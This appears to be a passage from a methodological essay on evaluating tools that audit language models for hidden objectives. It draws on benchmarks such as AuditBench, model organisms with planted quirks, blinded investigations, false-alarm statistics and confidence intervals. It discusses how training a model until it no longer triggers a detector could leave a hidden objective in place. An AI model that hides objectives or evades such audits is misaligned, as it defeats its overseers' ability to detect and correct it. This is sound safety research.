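A tool may still work when a simulation violates one of its assumptions. *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of linear regression. With enough data, its estimates are sound even if the errors aren't normally distributed, though textbooks often present normality as a requirement. An SAE might similarly tolerate features that tend to fire together but not features arranged in a circle. If a violation does make the tool fail, the evaluator has to ask whether real models violate the assumption too, and limit the claim about the tool until that is known.

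The simulations should also vary in difficulty. Weber and colleagues mention a contest for programs that analyze measurements of individual cells. Several programs were perfect on two of its datasets and none did well on a third, so these datasets could hardly separate the good programs from the rest.

Szablewski and colleagues show that matching the strength of planted behaviors is practical. Nearly all their model organisms showed their quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the reference organism's. To measure how high a tool could score by accident, they also used the judge for one quirk to score the tool's output for another. For instance, a list of tokens from the Italian-food model should get almost no credit from the submarine judge. But they matched each quirk at only one strength, so an evaluator should add weaker and stronger versions.

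The tool has to pass for every training method because an average can hide a failure. In AuditBench, averaged across tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which type best represents future models.

They also refined their tools on 12 models with six of the behaviors, because running full trials for every design choice would have been too slow. An evaluator who does this should leave the behaviors used for refinement out of the final score.

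### Blind investigators with equal budgets

Heinze and colleagues suggest that different people generate the data, analyze them and score the results. In an audit, one team would train the model organisms and clean models, a second would investigate them without knowing which were which, and a third would score the reports. Weber and colleagues describe an alternative in which each method's authors take part, so that every method runs at its best. Evaluators could do both, since any gap between the results that a method's authors get and those that outsiders get would show how much the tool depends on expertise.

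A comparison at equal budgets needs to define what counts toward the budget. AuditBench gave every agent the same number of tokens but didn't count tool outputs toward the limit. A fuller budget would include calls to the target model and any helper models, people's time, and the resources used to train the tool. Investigators without the tool could use the same total for more prompts. Since one SAE can be used in many audits, evaluators should report the comparison both with and without counting its training.

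Researchers should also report results for each behavior separately. Agents with Petri's transcripts did slightly worse overall than agents with chat alone, but they identified the models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. They identified the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, so the tool may have distracted them from questions that would have revealed the behavior. Using both approaches separately might work better than using either one alone.

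### Unmodified models

CHIVE provides a ready-made version of the last step for common behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues concede that it is useful only to the extent that prompt edits can test the kinds of causes people need interpretability tools to find. They are somewhat optimistic because many of their edits concern how the model interprets its input, such as an ambiguous sentence, and that interpretation happens inside the model.

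The overlap could be small for a hidden objective that rarely affects behavior. If the objective changes one answer in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to measure the effect of an edit. Passing tests on common behaviors also doesn't show how many natural hidden objectives a tool would detect, and that number can considerably change what a result means.

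### What an alarm would mean

Suppose a tool meets the claim above on model organisms, detecting 80% of hidden objectives with a 10% false-alarm rate, and that 5% of models have a hidden objective. All the rates here are invented, and nobody knows how common hidden objectives are. Among 1,000 models, 50 would have a hidden objective and 950 wouldn't. The last column shows what happens if the tool detects only 30% of natural cases.

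| | Detects 80% | Detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on models with a hidden objective | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| False alarms | 95 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Chance of a hidden objective after an alarm | 40/135 ≈ 30% | 15/110 ≈ 14% |
| Chance of a hidden objective after no alarm | 10/865 ≈ 1.2% | 35/890 ≈ 3.9% |

If a tool detects 80% of hidden objectives, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that a model has one from 5% to 1.2%. If the tool detects only 30%, the chance falls to 3.9%. A developer who assumed that the higher rate, measured on model organisms, also applied to natural cases would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than three if the lower rate were the true one.

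False alarms are easier to control because evaluators can make clean models to test. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1% for an alarm to mean an 80% chance of a hidden objective. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no alarms, compared with 29 to show that it is below 10%.

Even well-measured rates can stop applying if a developer trains a model until it no longer sets off the tool. The training may remove the signs the tool detects and leave the objective in place.

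### How many model organisms are enough?

Suppose a benchmark has the same structure as AuditBench, with 14 behaviors in four variants each, and a tool succeeds on 40 of the 56 models. The success rate *p* is 71%. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *n* is the number of independent tests and *z* is 1.96. With *n* = 56, the interval runs from about 59% to 82%.

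But results from four models with the same behavior aren't independent, because a tool that is good at finding flattery will probably find it in several of them. If we count each behavior once, a tool that finds 10 of 14 has the same 71% success rate, but its interval runs from about 45% to 88%.

The right answer usually lies between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between results on variants of one behavior, and each behavior has *m* variants, the effective number of tests is

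*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With four variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models are worth about 22 independent tests, and the interval is 51% to 86%.

New behaviors therefore add more information than new variants or repeated runs. AuditBench's 16 runs per model give a more precise success rate for that model, but they are little help in predicting a tool's success on a fifteenth behavior. *The Model Organism Lottery* has 61 trained organisms but only three quirks, which is enough for its purpose of comparing training methods. If a tool found all three quirks, the interval for its success rate on new quirks would still run from 44% to 100%.

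None of these results would establish that a tool detects at least 80% of behaviors. Finding 63 of 70 unrelated behaviors would, because the lower end of the interval is about 81%, but 70 is five times the number of behaviors in AuditBench.

### Is this too expensive, or too early?

Meeting these standards would take a lot of work. AuditBench's comparison of 13 tool configurations on 56 models, with 16 runs each, already required 11,648 investigations. Few research groups would have the resources for a benchmark five times as large and hundreds of clean models.

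Demanding numbers could also stop useful early research. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, point out that young sciences are often qualitative. The discovery of cells was qualitative, and it took decades to lead to quantitative methods such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. Weber and colleagues warn that unrepresentative benchmark data can make a good method look poor and discourage developers from pursuing it.

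Some of the steps are cheaper than they look. A full CHIVE evaluation costs about $3,300 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the target. About 40% of the $3,300 pays for five separate judgments of each explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues think one would probably be enough. AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery* have released their models, so developers can use these for early trials and save secret ones for the final test.

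A better answer to both objections is to make the standard depend on the claim. Heinze and colleagues propose this for new statistical methods, with phases modeled on those of drug trials. In phase I, researchers argue from theory that a method could work. In phase II, they test it in a narrow setting, and in phase III they compare it with alternatives across a wide range of settings. By the end of phase IV, they know when to use the method and when it fails.

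An interpretability paper reporting that a feature seems to represent suspicion would need only a clear claim and a negative control. A paper recommending a tool for audits would also need several kinds of model organism and blinded investigators. A developer who releases a model partly because a tool found nothing would need all six steps. Under this rule, scientists could have reported the discovery of cells without calculating an error rate, but a doctor who diagnoses cancer from a cell count would need one.

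Lan and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that interpretability is too young for standards. They want minimal guidelines that researchers can revise as they learn, and cite the reporting rules that biologists agreed on for microarray experiments in 2001. But they offer precedents rather than evidence that such guidelines would improve interpretability research, and the online platform they propose for developing the guidelines has no users yet.

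Defining phases also doesn't ensure that anyone does the later work. Heinze and colleagues looked at a sample of articles from four biostatistics journals and found that most belonged to phase I or II and only a few to phase IV. They blame funders and journals that prefer new methods to careful comparisons of existing ones.

Meanwhile, developers will have to make decisions with tools that haven't passed all six steps. An alarm from such a tool can still be useful, because investigators can follow it up by other means and may lose only time if it is false. If the tool raises no alarm, they have nothing to follow up, and a developer who drops another precaution as a result is relying entirely on a detection rate that nobody has measured.
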